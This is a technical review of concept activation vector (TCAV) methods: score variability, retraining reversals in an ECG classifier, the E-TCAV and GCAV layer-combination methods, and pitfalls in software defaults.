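With differences of means, both variances fall by a factor of 20, the same factor by which $N$ grows, and the score shows no sign of a plateau. With logistic regression, the score's variance falls by a factor of only 2.3, but the vector's variance also falls by a factor much smaller than 20. The plateau may therefore arise partly because the vector has not yet converged. Borderline inputs could still contribute, because the two methods converge to different directions and an input can be neutral for one but not the other. But the plateau can't depend on the network and the class alone.

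This result supports Schnoor and colleagues in the dispute over how to divide a fixed pool of random examples. With differences of means, training one vector on 200 random examples would work about as well as averaging 20 scores from runs of ten, since both approaches divide the variance of a single run of ten by 20. The single large run is also less likely to pull the score towards 0.5. To show that splitting helps, Wenkmann and Garreau divide 2,000 rows of the income data among a growing number of runs.

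How much the scores vary depends strongly on the network, and so does the number of random examples needed. At the third stage of ResNet50, logistic regression scores have a fitted standard deviation of 0.09 with ten random images and 0.03 with 200. In the first hidden layer of the income network, SVM scores for "male" have a standard deviation of 0.48 with ten random examples, so most are near 0 or 1. With 200 examples, the standard deviation is still 0.32.

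Variability also depends on the layer, but the layer with the most stable vector doesn't necessarily give the most stable score. For all three methods in the larger table, the part of the vector's variance that shrinks with $N$ is smaller at ResNet50's third stage than at its second. With logistic regression and ten random images, however, the score varies more at the third stage (a standard deviation of 0.09 against 0.07). It varies less there only with larger samples.

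Wenkmann and Garreau also drew subsets of different sizes from each concept's pool of examples. Larger subsets gave more stable vectors and sensitivities in all four kinds of data, but the scores improved less smoothly. If no example appears twice in a subset, part of this trend results from the sampling itself. As subsets approach the size of the pool, they contain nearly the same examples, so the variation disappears even if the pool represents the concept poorly. A stricter test would compare pools collected by different people.

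In the income network, fitting the vectors with a stronger penalty on large weights made both the vectors and the scores more stable. The sensitivities varied more when each activation was divided by its largest absolute value than when the activations were left unscaled. Three optimisers gave different amounts of variance but the same downward trend. Two analysts who use different settings can therefore see different amounts of noise in the same network, though such settings rarely seem important enough to mention in a paper.

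Wenkmann and Garreau timed their fits on a laptop and plotted the times against $N$ and against CAV variance. Their factor of 1.5 for doubling the number of runs applies to the Captum library, and they expect other implementations to behave differently.

### Retraining the network

All these experiments keep the network fixed. A simple model shows what that leaves out. Suppose that the score from run $r$ on network $j$ is

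$$T_{jr} = \mu + u_j + e_{jr},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all networks that the same architecture and data could produce, $u_j$ is the deviation of one trained network, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_{jr}$ is the estimation noise of one run, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs are independent, the average over $M$ networks with $s$ runs each has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Ms} .$$

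With one network, more runs shrink only the second term. Suppose $\tau = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.10$. Training 200 vectors on one network gives an average with a standard deviation of 0.150, almost all of it due to the choice of network. Training 40 vectors on each of five networks requires the same number of fits, plus the retraining, and reduces the standard deviation to 0.067.

Whether $u_j$ counts as an error depends on the question. For a hospital that wants to know how its own diagnostic network works, $\mu + u_j$ is the right answer, and other networks don't matter. But a claim that networks trained on heart recordings rely on irregular beats is about $\mu$, and results from one network can't support it, however many vectors they include.

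Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, retrained a network to test such a claim. Their classifier detects atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second windows of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The data come from 84 recordings, each about a day long. On patients it had not seen, the original network reached an AUC of 0.976, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen window with fibrillation higher than a randomly chosen window without it 97.6% of the time.

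The researchers tested three concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They tested each after the second, third and fourth of the network's four main blocks. For each of the nine combinations, they trained 200 CAVs by logistic regression, each on a fresh subsample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without. They also trained 200 null vectors on randomly labelled windows. They checked whether the two groups differed with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "null" among the scores, and corrected for testing nine combinations.

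In the original network, the direction of each concept's effect changed with depth. Irregular timing and ectopic beats were positively associated with a prediction of fibrillation at the early depth and negatively associated with it at the middle depth. Distance to a rhythm change was positively associated with that prediction at the first two depths and strongly negatively associated with it at the last. Eight of the nine results were significant.

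Fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, so a vector for irregular timing might just be a vector for fibrillation. To rule this out, Jennah and colleagues retrained the vectors only on windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. At the last depth, irregular timing switched from negative to positive, and ectopic beats became significant. At the middle depth, distance to a rhythm change was no longer significant. This control doesn't remove other differences between the windows, such as those between patients.

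They then trained four more copies of the network with different model seeds, keeping the patient split and all other settings the same. They ran the full analysis with the fibrillation control on each copy. In the table, a plus sign means a score above the null score, a minus sign means a score below it, and brackets mark results that are not significant.

| Concept | Depth | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Published verdict |
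|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | + | + | (+) | Reversed |
| Irregular timing | Last | + | (−) | + | (−) | + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | + | + | + | Reversed |
| Ectopic beats | Last | + | (−) | + | + | + | Inconclusive |
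| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | − | − | − | + | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − | − | − | − | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Last | − | (+) | − | + | + | Reversed |

Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as reversed. Under their rule, a result replicates only if it is significant and in the same direction in all five networks. Distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth was not significant in the original network, so it should count as inconclusive, which changes the totals to two replicated, three inconclusive and four reversed. This result is still close to a replication, since its direction is the same in all five networks and it is significant in four.

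The rule for reversals is lenient in the other direction, because one significant result with the opposite sign is enough. The four reversals don't depend on this leniency. In each of them, at least two copies significantly contradict the original, and for ectopic beats at the middle depth and distance to a rhythm change at the early depth, three do. (The paper mentions only one combination with three dissenting copies.)

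If statistical significance is ignored, the five networks agree on the direction in three of the nine rows, split four to one in one row, and split three to two in the other five. If every sign were a coin flip, all five networks would agree in one row out of 16 on average, and five or six of the nine rows would split three to two. Three unanimous rows are therefore more than chance would usually produce, but the other six look much like coin flips. This comparison is rough because the same five networks supply all nine rows.

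Estimation noise can't easily explain the reversals, since each sign comes from an average over 200 vectors and most of the opposing signs are significant. But with 200 vectors per network, even a small difference from the null score can be significant. Two networks with average scores of 0.53 and 0.47 could count as a reversal, even though both scores are practically neutral. A change from 0.9 to 0.1 would be far more serious, and the signs alone don't distinguish the two cases.

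A real reversal could also have more than one explanation. The retrained network may use irregular timing differently, or both networks may use it the same way while the classifier's weights pick up another signal that happens to accompany it in one network's activations. Repeating the analysis with differences of means would help to separate these explanations, because unrelated variation affects that method less.

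The sign changes with depth also differ between training runs. For irregular timing, the association in the original network goes from positive to negative and back to positive between the early and last depths. None of the four retrained copies repeats this sequence, nor do any of them repeat the original sequences for the other two concepts. For ectopic beats, the sign changes with depth in the original network, but three of the copies have a positive association at every depth. An account of how a network first uses a concept one way and then another may therefore describe only a single training run. The same could be true of the conflicts between layers for "cross" and "striped" in image networks, and attributing those conflicts to the architecture would require retraining the networks.

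This small study covers one architecture and one dataset, and Jennah and colleagues caution that five networks can show that reversals occur but not how often. Five networks are also too few to confirm a result. If only 55% of all retrained copies gave a positive association, all five would still be positive about 5% of the time, so five positive results show with 95% confidence only that the share is at least about 55%. To show with the same confidence that at least 80% of copies share a direction, a study would need 14 networks that all agree.

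## Tests of methods that avoid choosing a single layer

Scores can differ between layers even in one fixed network, so an analyst has to decide which to report. Two methods are meant to make that decision unnecessary. E-TCAV, by Aslam and colleagues, computes scores only at the penultimate layer and also uses them for the few layers just before it. GCAV, by He and colleagues, merges the CAVs of many layers into a single "global" vector.

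### E-TCAV: one layer for the whole final block

E-TCAV relies on the all-or-nothing scores of the penultimate layer, which Aslam and colleagues prove as follows. The logit of class $k$ is $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the class's weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The gradient of this function is $w_k$, whatever the activations $a$ are, so the concept sensitivity to a CAV $v$ is

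$$S = w_k \cdot v$$

for every input. The TCAV score of a single run is therefore 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise.

The proof covers any layer that has only linear operations after it, including the last convolutional block of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, since average pooling is linear. For networks with a nonlinear function inside their output stage, such as the language model RoBERTa, Aslam and colleagues use the layer just after that function.

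At the penultimate layer, the class's own inputs therefore don't affect the score. The score of "striped" for the zebra class would be the same if the analyst tested it on photographs of lorries. An ordinary TCAV score of 0.7 can mean that moving toward "striped" raises the zebra output for 70% of zebra images. A multi-run TCAV score of 0.7 at this layer means that the CAV formed an acute angle with the zebra weights in 70% of the runs, so it measures uncertainty about the vector rather than differences between images.

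The method also saves time, because one dot product replaces a forward and a backward pass for every class image. Aslam and colleagues measured savings of 13% to 32% compared with ordinary TCAV. The savings are limited because the analyst still has to run the concept and random examples through the network and fit the CAVs.

### How well the penultimate layer represents earlier ones

To test the substitution, Aslam and colleagues define an agreement score. Pick a threshold between 0 and 1 and ask whether two layers' TCAV scores fall on the same side of it. They disagree only if the threshold lies between the two scores, so the share of thresholds that produce a disagreement is the distance between the scores. Averaging over all thresholds and over a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ gives

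$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \lvert T_{c,l} - T_{c,p} \rvert ,$$

where $T_{c,l}$ is the score of concept $c$ at the earlier layer and $T_{c,p}$ its score at the penultimate layer. In other words, agreement is 1 minus the mean absolute difference.

An agreement of 0.5 does not show that the layers agree, because an earlier layer that always scores a neutral 0.5 would reach it if the penultimate scores were all 0 or 1. Values well below 0.5 mean the layers tend to contradict each other. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below neutral, so scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have an agreement of 0.8 even though they support opposite conclusions.

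The experiments cover 28 concepts in 50 combinations of class and concept, with 30 CAVs per concept. Three image networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3) classified four kinds of images:

- **CelebA:** photographs of faces, which the networks sorted by hair colour or gender.
- **ISIC:** skin lesions, which they sorted into melanoma and other conditions.
- **SCDB:** synthetic pictures of shapes, in which combinations of smaller shapes define two classes.
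- **ImageNet:** photographs of animals, with "striped" as the only concept.

RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The comparison covers five layers before the penultimate one in each image network, and the table shows the average agreement over the resulting 15 layers.

| Dataset | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| ISIC | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SCDB | 0.79 | 0.63 |
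| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In RoBERTa, the difference of means gave perfect agreement at all five layers tested, while agreement with the SVM was between 0.44 and 0.70. Aslam and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for good agreement. Of the 60 combinations of image layer and dataset, 45 exceeded this threshold with the difference of means and 35 with the SVM.

Some of this agreement follows from algebra, because difference-of-means CAVs from the same examples always match across a linear step such as average pooling. Eight of the 60 values are for comparisons between the last block of ResNet50 or InceptionV3 and the layer after pooling. Six are 1.000, and the other two, both for SCDB, are slightly lower, probably because the CAVs at the two layers came from different draws of examples.

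The same pair of layers is a good test of the SVM, since no nonlinear step separates them and any disagreement must come from the fitting. In InceptionV3 on CelebA, where the network had learned to recognise blond hair, the SVM's agreement across the pooling step was only 0.420. After pooling, the score of the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class was 1 in all 30 runs. Before pooling, the mean was 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, as 16 scores of 1 and 14 of 0 would give. An analyst could easily mistake this for a difference in what the two layers represent.

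### Where the substitution fails

The lowest agreement on ImageNet occurs in ResNet50:

| ResNet50 block, from last to earliest | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| layer3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

At the earliest block, the difference-of-means scores differ from the penultimate-layer scores by 0.756 on average, so most of them must indicate the opposite effect. The SVM scores differ by 0.443, which is close to what neutral scores would produce. This matches an earlier finding by Nicolson and colleagues that "striped" favoured tigers near the output of their ResNet-50 but seemed irrelevant in earlier layers.

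Aslam and colleagues recommend E-TCAV for the last five layers, some of which come before the final stage in ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Within the final stage of these two networks, difference-of-means agreement exceeds 0.75 in 22 of 24 cases (including the eight that follow from algebra). In the stage before it, agreement exceeds 0.75 in only eight of 16 cases, so a recommendation limited to the final stage would fit these data better.

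DenseNet121 has a failure that distance from the output can't explain. On CelebA, the layer right next to the penultimate one has an agreement of 0.200, while the two layers before that have 0.999 and 0.964. CelebA contributes two combinations from the hair network and eight from the gender network, which used the concepts bald, moustache, lipstick and necktie. In the hair network, the necktie's score for non-blond hair was 1.000 at both layers. If the score for blond hair also agreed and all combinations count equally, an average of 0.200 means that all eight gender combinations were completely reversed.

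DenseNet's design may be responsible. Each of its layers adds 32 channels to those it receives, and 1,024 channels reach the output stage. If the researchers recorded only what the last layer adds, that layer's CAV covers about 3% of the channels that the penultimate layer receives. A concept could well have one effect through these 32 channels and the opposite effect through all 1,024.

On ImageNet, agreement is higher with SVMs than with differences of means at nine of the 15 layers. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means finds a worse direction when the classification problem is complex, and they recommend the SVM for such problems. Noise could produce the same result, because it pulls average scores towards 0.5, which lowers agreement between layers that really agree and raises it between layers that really conflict. The figures fit this explanation. With differences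 of means, 29 of the 60 values are at least 0.95 and six are below 0.5, compared with five and four for SVMs. Choosing the fitting method by how well it makes the layers agree is also risky, because this favours whichever method hides a real conflict.

### Zero spread between runs

The difference of means also varied less between runs than the SVM. Across 13 combinations of network and dataset, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the SVM. Its standard deviation was lower in every combination except SCDB in ResNet50 and SCDB in InceptionV3. For the necktie in the hair networks, the difference of means scored 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000 at all 15 layers tested.

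At a layer where every score is 0 or 1, a small spread shows only that the sign rarely changed between runs, as with Martin's scores near the output. If a share $p$ of runs gives a score of 1, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it gives no information beyond the mean. If all 30 runs give the same sign, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least about 90% of all such runs would give that sign. The scores don't show how large the effect is or how accurately the analyst knows it. Suppose $w_k \cdot v$ averages 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.001 for one concept, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 for another. Both concepts would almost always score 1, although one effect is a thousand times larger and both estimates have an error of 25%.

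The smoothed vote of Schnoor and colleagues would restore scores between 0 and 1 at the penultimate layer with almost no extra computation. Since all inputs share one gradient there, the whole class has a single ratio $t$ of estimated sensitivity to its standard deviation, and the calibrated score is $\Phi(t)$. A sensitivity one standard deviation above zero then scores 0.84 and one four standard deviations above zero scores 0.99997, while ordinary TCAV gives both a score of 1.

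All-or-nothing scores do not fully explain the stability of the difference of means. Several of the necktie layers have nonlinear functions after them, so middle values were possible there, and the SVM produced some in DenseNet121's last layer, where its scores averaged 0.452 with a standard deviation of 0.340. Martin's repeated runs are clearer evidence, because the difference of means also reduced the spread at a middle block, where the scores were not all-or-nothing.

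But stable scores can still be wrong, or at least contradict each other across layers. DenseNet121 had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 on CelebA, even though its last and penultimate layers gave opposite results.

Schnoor and colleagues separated noise from error more directly in an experiment on bird photographs. They tested ten attributes and ten species, retraining the CAVs 250 times in each setting. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV trained on all the photographs together partly represents species. They therefore built a reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. As the number of examples grew from 40 to 400, the class scores varied less between runs, but the error of some smoothed scores against this reference rose slightly, because the CAV became a better estimate of a direction that partly represents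 species.

### GCAV: building one vector from many layers

He and colleagues start from ordinary SVM CAVs. For each concept, they use 50 images and ten sets of 50 random images, which gives ten CAVs per layer. They then train three components in sequence.

Each layer has its own autoencoder. The encoder compresses a CAV to 4,096 numbers (2,048 for ResNet50V2), and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original direction from them. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction. With ten CAVs per concept, networks of this size could memorise their inputs.

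**Alignment.** A further network, the projection head, moves the compressed vectors into a shared space by contrastive learning, which pulls chosen pairs together and pushes others apart. For a vector $z_a$, the vector $z_p$ to pull closer is the same concept's CAV from another layer. The vectors $z_n$ to push away are CAVs from the same layer that separate one random set from another. With cosine similarity written as $\mathrm{sim}$, the loss is

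$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\eta}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\eta} + \sum_n e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_n)/\eta}} ,$$

where $\eta$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. With $\eta = 0.5$ and one random vector, similarities of 0.8 to the matching vector and 0.2 to the random one give a loss of 0.26, while equal similarities give 0.69. A second term, with three times the weight, penalises the projection head for turning a vector away from its original direction.

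With these pairs, the loss pushes "striped" away from meaningless vectors but not from "dotted" or "zigzagged", so this step does not keep different concepts apart. It also relies on the assumption that a concept's CAVs from two layers should be similar, which Nicolson and colleagues doubt.

The last component, fusion, uses an attention mechanism to compute how strongly each layer's vector should influence the others. It receives the aligned vectors with a code for each layer's position, reweights them and averages the results into one global vector. Each layer's decoder then projects this vector back into the layer's own activation space. He and colleagues run ordinary TCAV with the decoded vectors and call the results TGCAV scores. The method still gives one score per layer, but all the scores are derived from the same global vector.

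The loss for this step is

$$3 \times \text{(variance of the TCAV scores across layers)} + 1 \times \text{(change in direction)} .$$

The second term compares each decoded global vector with the vector the decoder would produce from that layer's own aligned CAV. Training uses a smooth approximation of the count of positive sensitivities because the count itself has no useful gradient.

The fusion step needs inputs and gradients from the class under test to compute the variance, and training adjusts the global vector based on the scores it will later produce. The global vector for "striped" can therefore differ between tests on zebras and tigers, whereas an ordinary CAV is the same for both.

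### What happens to the scores

The spread across layers fell for all nine combinations of class and concept in each of three networks. On average, the standard deviation dropped from 0.168 to 0.053 in GoogleNet, from 0.096 to 0.045 in ResNet50V2 and from 0.108 to 0.034 in MobileNetV2. These are the GoogleNet results:

| Class and concept | Mean, TCAV | Mean, TGCAV | Standard deviation, TCAV | Standard deviation, TGCAV |
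|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| Zebra, striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zebra, zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Spider web, cobwebbed | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.140 | 0.109 |
| Spider web, porous | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.037 |
| Spider web, blotchy | 0.459 | 0.393 | 0.210 | 0.057 |
| Honeycomb, honeycombed | 0.836 | 0.897 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
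| Honeycomb, stratified | 0.579 | 0.574 | 0.164 | 0.059 |
| Honeycomb, paisley | 0.464 | 0.448 | 0.106 | 0.029 |

He and colleagues also report a range ratio, defined as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest. Since no score is negative, this ratio can't exceed 1, yet their value for "dotted" in GoogleNet is 1.576 before merging. Dividing by the mean instead would explain such values, and the gap between the highest and lowest "dotted" scores would then be about 0.73. The entry for "car" and the class "cab" can't be right under either definition, because the TGCAV scores have a range ratio of 0.103 and a standard deviation of 0.098, and a standard deviation can hardly be larger than half the range. The standard deviations and means are safer to use than the range ratios.

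Training directly penalises variance across layers, so lower variance shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the scores are correct. When He and colleagues removed the terms that preserve direction, the scores at all layers collapsed to about 0.5. Such scores are consistent across layers but give no information about how the model classifies zebras.

| Setting, "striped" for zebra in GoogleNet | Mean | Standard deviation |
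|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| Full method, variance and direction weighted 3:1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Weighted 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| Weighted 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| Without alignment | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| Without fusion | 0.672 | 0.220 |
| Contrastive and direction terms weighted 3:1 instead of 1:3 | 0.510 | 0.143 |

With equal weights on variance and direction, the spread is nearly as large as in ordinary TCAV, and with a lower weight on variance it is slightly larger. Compressing and aligning the CAVs without fusing them also increases the spread, for "dotted" and "zigzagged" as well. So the improvement depends heavily on the fusion step and the strength of its penalty. Since alignment alone does not help, poor alignment between separately computed CAVs is probably not the main source of disagreement.

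The mean is just as sensitive to the settings, which can make stripes appear to have a strong effect on zebras (0.844) or practically none (0.510). Without a known answer, there is no way to tell which setting is right. The method even separates "striped" from "dotted" better without the alignment step (means of 0.844 and 0.299) than with it (0.699 and 0.373).

He and colleagues argue that merging also removes misleadingly high scores for irrelevant concepts. This happens in GoogleNet, where "zigzagged" falls from 0.647 to a neutral 0.503. In MobileNetV2, however, "zigzagged" scores higher than "striped" for zebras both before merging (0.618 against 0.601) and after (0.628 against 0.600). For the honeycomb class in the same network, merging shrinks the lead of "honeycombed" over "stratified" from 0.098 to 0.003.

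Two further tests measured more than consistency across layers. In heat maps of where a concept appears in an image, the merged vectors marked the zebra's body more narrowly and included less of the background, but the paper shows only three examples. The other test was an attack that altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at one GoogleNet block resembled those of "striped" images. At that block, the attack raised the ordinary score for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96, but the TGCAV score only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the TGCAV score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, a larger increase than at the attacked block. Merging weakened the attack but spread its effect to layers it had not targeted, and the average still moved from below neutral to above it.

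### If layers hold different aspects of a concept

Both methods work best if a concept has one meaning throughout the layers they combine, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't.

E-TCAV is compatible with this view if the analyst reads its score as describing only the end of the network. The pooling comparison shows that poor fitting can create conflicts between layers that hold the same information, and using the difference of means remedies those conflicts. But the ImageNet results show that a more stable vector doesn't remove every conflict. If the early blocks of ResNet50 represent edges and the late ones represent patterned fur, the low agreement between them is correct, and replacing the early score with the penultimate layer's score would give the wrong answer about edges.

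GCAV is harder to reconcile with real differences between layers, because its variance penalty works against them as well as against errors. The direction term limits this effect, but by default it has only a third of the weight. A fair test would check whether the merged score matches a network's known rules better than the separate layer scores do. The Elements network is one candidate, since its rules are known and "cross" has opposite effects at neighbouring layers.

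### Averages and votes

The simplest way to combine layers is to average their TCAV scores. He and colleagues report these averages for ordinary TCAV, so their results allow a comparison of averaging with merging. Their three classes and three networks give nine rankings of three concepts each. The plain average and the merged vector put the concepts in the same order in eight of the nine. In the ninth, "striped" averages just above "zigzagged", while their merged scores are tied. Merging increased the relevant concept's lead over its closest rival in four cases and reduced it in five. For ranking concepts, the three stages of training that merging requires gave almost no benefit over a plain average.

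An average can hide disagreement between layers. The mean of 0.463 for "dotted" in GoogleNet looks neutral, but the underlying scores are probably about 0.73 apart. Reporting the standard deviation across layers alongside the mean would show this disagreement with no extra work, whereas GCAV removes the evidence of it. Averaging also still requires choosing which layers to include. The averages for ResNet50V2 cover six blocks of one stage and three of the next, so the earlier stage has two-thirds of the weight. The layers' errors also don't cancel as independent errors would, because all the CAVs come from the same examples.

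A vote counts how many layers score above the null score. The layer consistency score of Nicolson and colleagues is in effect the margin of such a vote, but it doesn't show whether most layers are above or below the null score. Votes and averages can disagree. With a null score of 0.5, layer scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 give a three-to-one vote for a positive effect, but their average is 0.425. When scores are close to the null score, a little noise in the vector can also change a layer's vote.

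Research on language models includes more elaborate schemes, mostly for probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect deception, gives each layer's probe equal weight but drops any probe whose training loss is 0.6 or more. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69, so the rule excludes only probes that have learned very little, and the probes at all six layers passed. The rule uses only training data, which keeps the analyst from choosing layers that give the result they want. A similar rule would be easy to add to TCAV.

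*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that learns the weights instead, by applying one shared classifier to each layer's features and training a linear layer to combine the outputs. This training requires labels that mark which texts contain false statements. An analyst who uses TCAV normally has no labels for how much a concept matters to a class, so they cannot learn the weights this way. GCAV relies on agreement between layers, which is a poor substitute for such labels.

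For steering a model's output, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids choosing a layer by adding a separate concept vector at every layer at once. TCAV could do the same. For small steps, the combined effect on a class output is the sum of the separate effects,

$$S_{\text{all}}(x) = \sum_l c_l \, S_l(x) ,$$

where $S_l(x)$ is the concept sensitivity at layer $l$ and $c_l$ is the length of the step there. The score would be the fraction of inputs for which this sum is positive. If an input has sensitivities of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1 at three layers and the steps are equal, the sum is positive, although two of the three layers would vote against the concept. Such a score keeps the size of each layer's effect and allows the vectors to represent different things. But the analyst has to choose the step lengths, and a layer with large gradients could dominate the result.

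## What published studies do about layers and repeated runs, and what they are advised to do

Few applied studies combine layers. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and in computer vision research on well-known datasets. Almost none checked whether the vectors are consistent across layers, mix in other concepts or depend on where in the image the concept appears. Those that did only computed CAVs at several layers.

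The review names nine papers that could have benefited from such checks. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking consistency across layers for six of them: Lucieri et al. (2020) on skin lesions, Fürböck et al. (2022) on breast cancer, Yan et al. (2023) on skin cancer, and Ramaswamy et al. (2022), Ghosh et al. (2023) and Yuksekgonul et al. (2023) on general image datasets. They recommend only other checks for the remaining three, Graziani et al. (2020), Pfau et al. (2020) and McGrath et al. (2022). Their summary table doesn't give layer counts or the total number of papers, so readers can't tell from it how common single-layer studies are.

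Nicolson and colleagues examine only Yan et al. in detail. That paper uses CAVs from a single layer of a skin cancer network, and the concern is that another layer might hold a different aspect of the same concept. No published TCAV score is in question, because the paper doesn't compute any. Yan et al. used private images, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a similar network on public ones and computed TCAV scores at several layers. The scores for rulers conflicted. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, which some cameras leave in the photograph, but the standard deviations were large. Testing more layers therefore didn't settle what the network does, but it showed that a result from one layer would have looked more certain than it was.

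### Recent applications

A handful of recent papers differ in their practice, but they are too few to show how common each choice is. Several favour late layers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the penultimate layer because deeper layers tend to separate high-level concepts, but adds that the right choice depends on the concept and the architecture. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes a common assumption that single neurons match human concepts, especially in layers close to the output.

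*TPCAV*, which applies the method to networks trained on genomic data, fits an SVM at a selected layer and treats a high F-score (which combines precision and recall) as a sign that the layer holds the concept. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, uses the difference of means and cites Martin's work on that method's robustness. Its contrast examples show other concepts instead of random content, so each vector also depends on which other concepts are in the set.

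*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) trains CAVs on 20 pairs of positive and negative image sets for each of two concepts, polyps and surgical instruments. The researchers average the CAV weights over the 20 pairs and inspect the 9 to 12 channels with the highest averages. Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but an average alone doesn't show whether a channel ranked high for all 20 pairs or only a few.

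Rahman and colleagues run the whole scoring procedure 20 times, with new concept images and new random images each time. They report the mean score minus the null score and use a Welch test, corrected for testing seven concepts. Redrawing the concept images improves on the usual procedure, but the smallest pool had 142 images and each run used 60. Two runs from that pool share about 25 concept images on average, so the spread between runs understates how much a fresh collection of images would change the score. The 20 null runs also share one fixed random set. If that set is unusual, all 20 null scores shift together, and the test can't detect it.

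Some studies that examine TCAV itself train many more vectors per concept and layer. Eggen and colleagues train 50, and Jennah and colleagues train 200.

### What the software does by default

The common libraries leave the choice of layer to the user. Captum and the original code by Kim and colleagues take a list of layers, and Xplique, a library from the DEEL research project, takes one target layer. Users may simply copy the layer from an example. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE to find concepts automatically, and the sample command for ACE uses a single middle layer of GoogleNet.

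The examples differ more on the number of runs. Ghorbani and colleagues' command uses 40 random sets, and their instructions recommend more than 20. The sample call for the original code uses two, which is enough to check that the code works but not to measure variation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs is about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With 20 runs, it is 0.76 to 1.46 times.

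Captum's default classifier shuffles the examples, trains on two thirds of them by stochastic gradient descent, and reports its accuracy on the remaining third. Captum trains one vector per layer for each pair of concept and random set, and returns the scores without a standard deviation or a significance test. Its *TCAV NLP* tutorial imports a SciPy function for the test. The tutorial also fixes the random seed so that other people can reproduce the same vector, but this doesn't make the vector more typical of other runs.

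Several details of the code can mislead an analyst who wants to measure variation:

- **Saved vectors:** Captum stores each CAV on disk and loads it the next time it meets the same concept numbers, layer and model name. A second call can therefore return exactly the same score because no new training took place. To get a new vector, the analyst has to give each random set its own number or force retraining.
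- **Retrained networks:** The model name has a default value. If the analyst retrains the network with another model seed and keeps the same name and folder, Captum combines the new network's gradients with the old network's CAVs. The resulting scores are meaningless, since the activations of the two networks don't correspond.
- **The second score:** For a concept and a random set, Captum returns two scores per layer, such as 0.58 and 0.42. The second looks like a null score, but the code computes it by reversing the concept's vector. The two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, so the second contains almost no new information.
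- **Magnitude:** Captum also returns a "magnitude" score. The documentation defines it as the positive sensitivities' share of the total, but the code computes the plain average of the sensitivities. That average depends on the length of the vector and the size of the gradients, so it is not comparable between layers.

### Rules for choosing a layer

The network may not use a concept at the layer where classifier accuracy is highest, although that layer is easy to choose because the software already reports accuracy. Accuracy shows only that a classifier can read the concept from the layer. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues raised the accuracy for medical concepts by changing the contrast images, but the TCAV scores looked much the same.

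The measured accuracy is also noisy. With 50 concept images and 50 random ones, Captum holds out 33 images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If ten layers have similar accuracies, the highest score is mostly due to a lucky split. Accuracy is more useful for excluding layers, as Nicolson and colleagues did when they required at least 90% in their main experiments.

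There are better arguments for choosing late layers. Nicolson and colleagues argue that early activations may contain more information that is irrelevant to the prediction, and that late layers can represent more complex concepts. Their classifiers tended to be more accurate in layers closer to the output. The exceptions were dark corners and dark borders in the melanoma network, for which accuracy fell in later layers. These concepts depend on position in the image, and the later CAVs distinguished less between positions. A late layer is therefore a reasonable starting point for "zebra" or "car", but a poor one for concepts that depend on position, such as dark borders. The very last layer also has the drawback of producing all-or-nothing scores.

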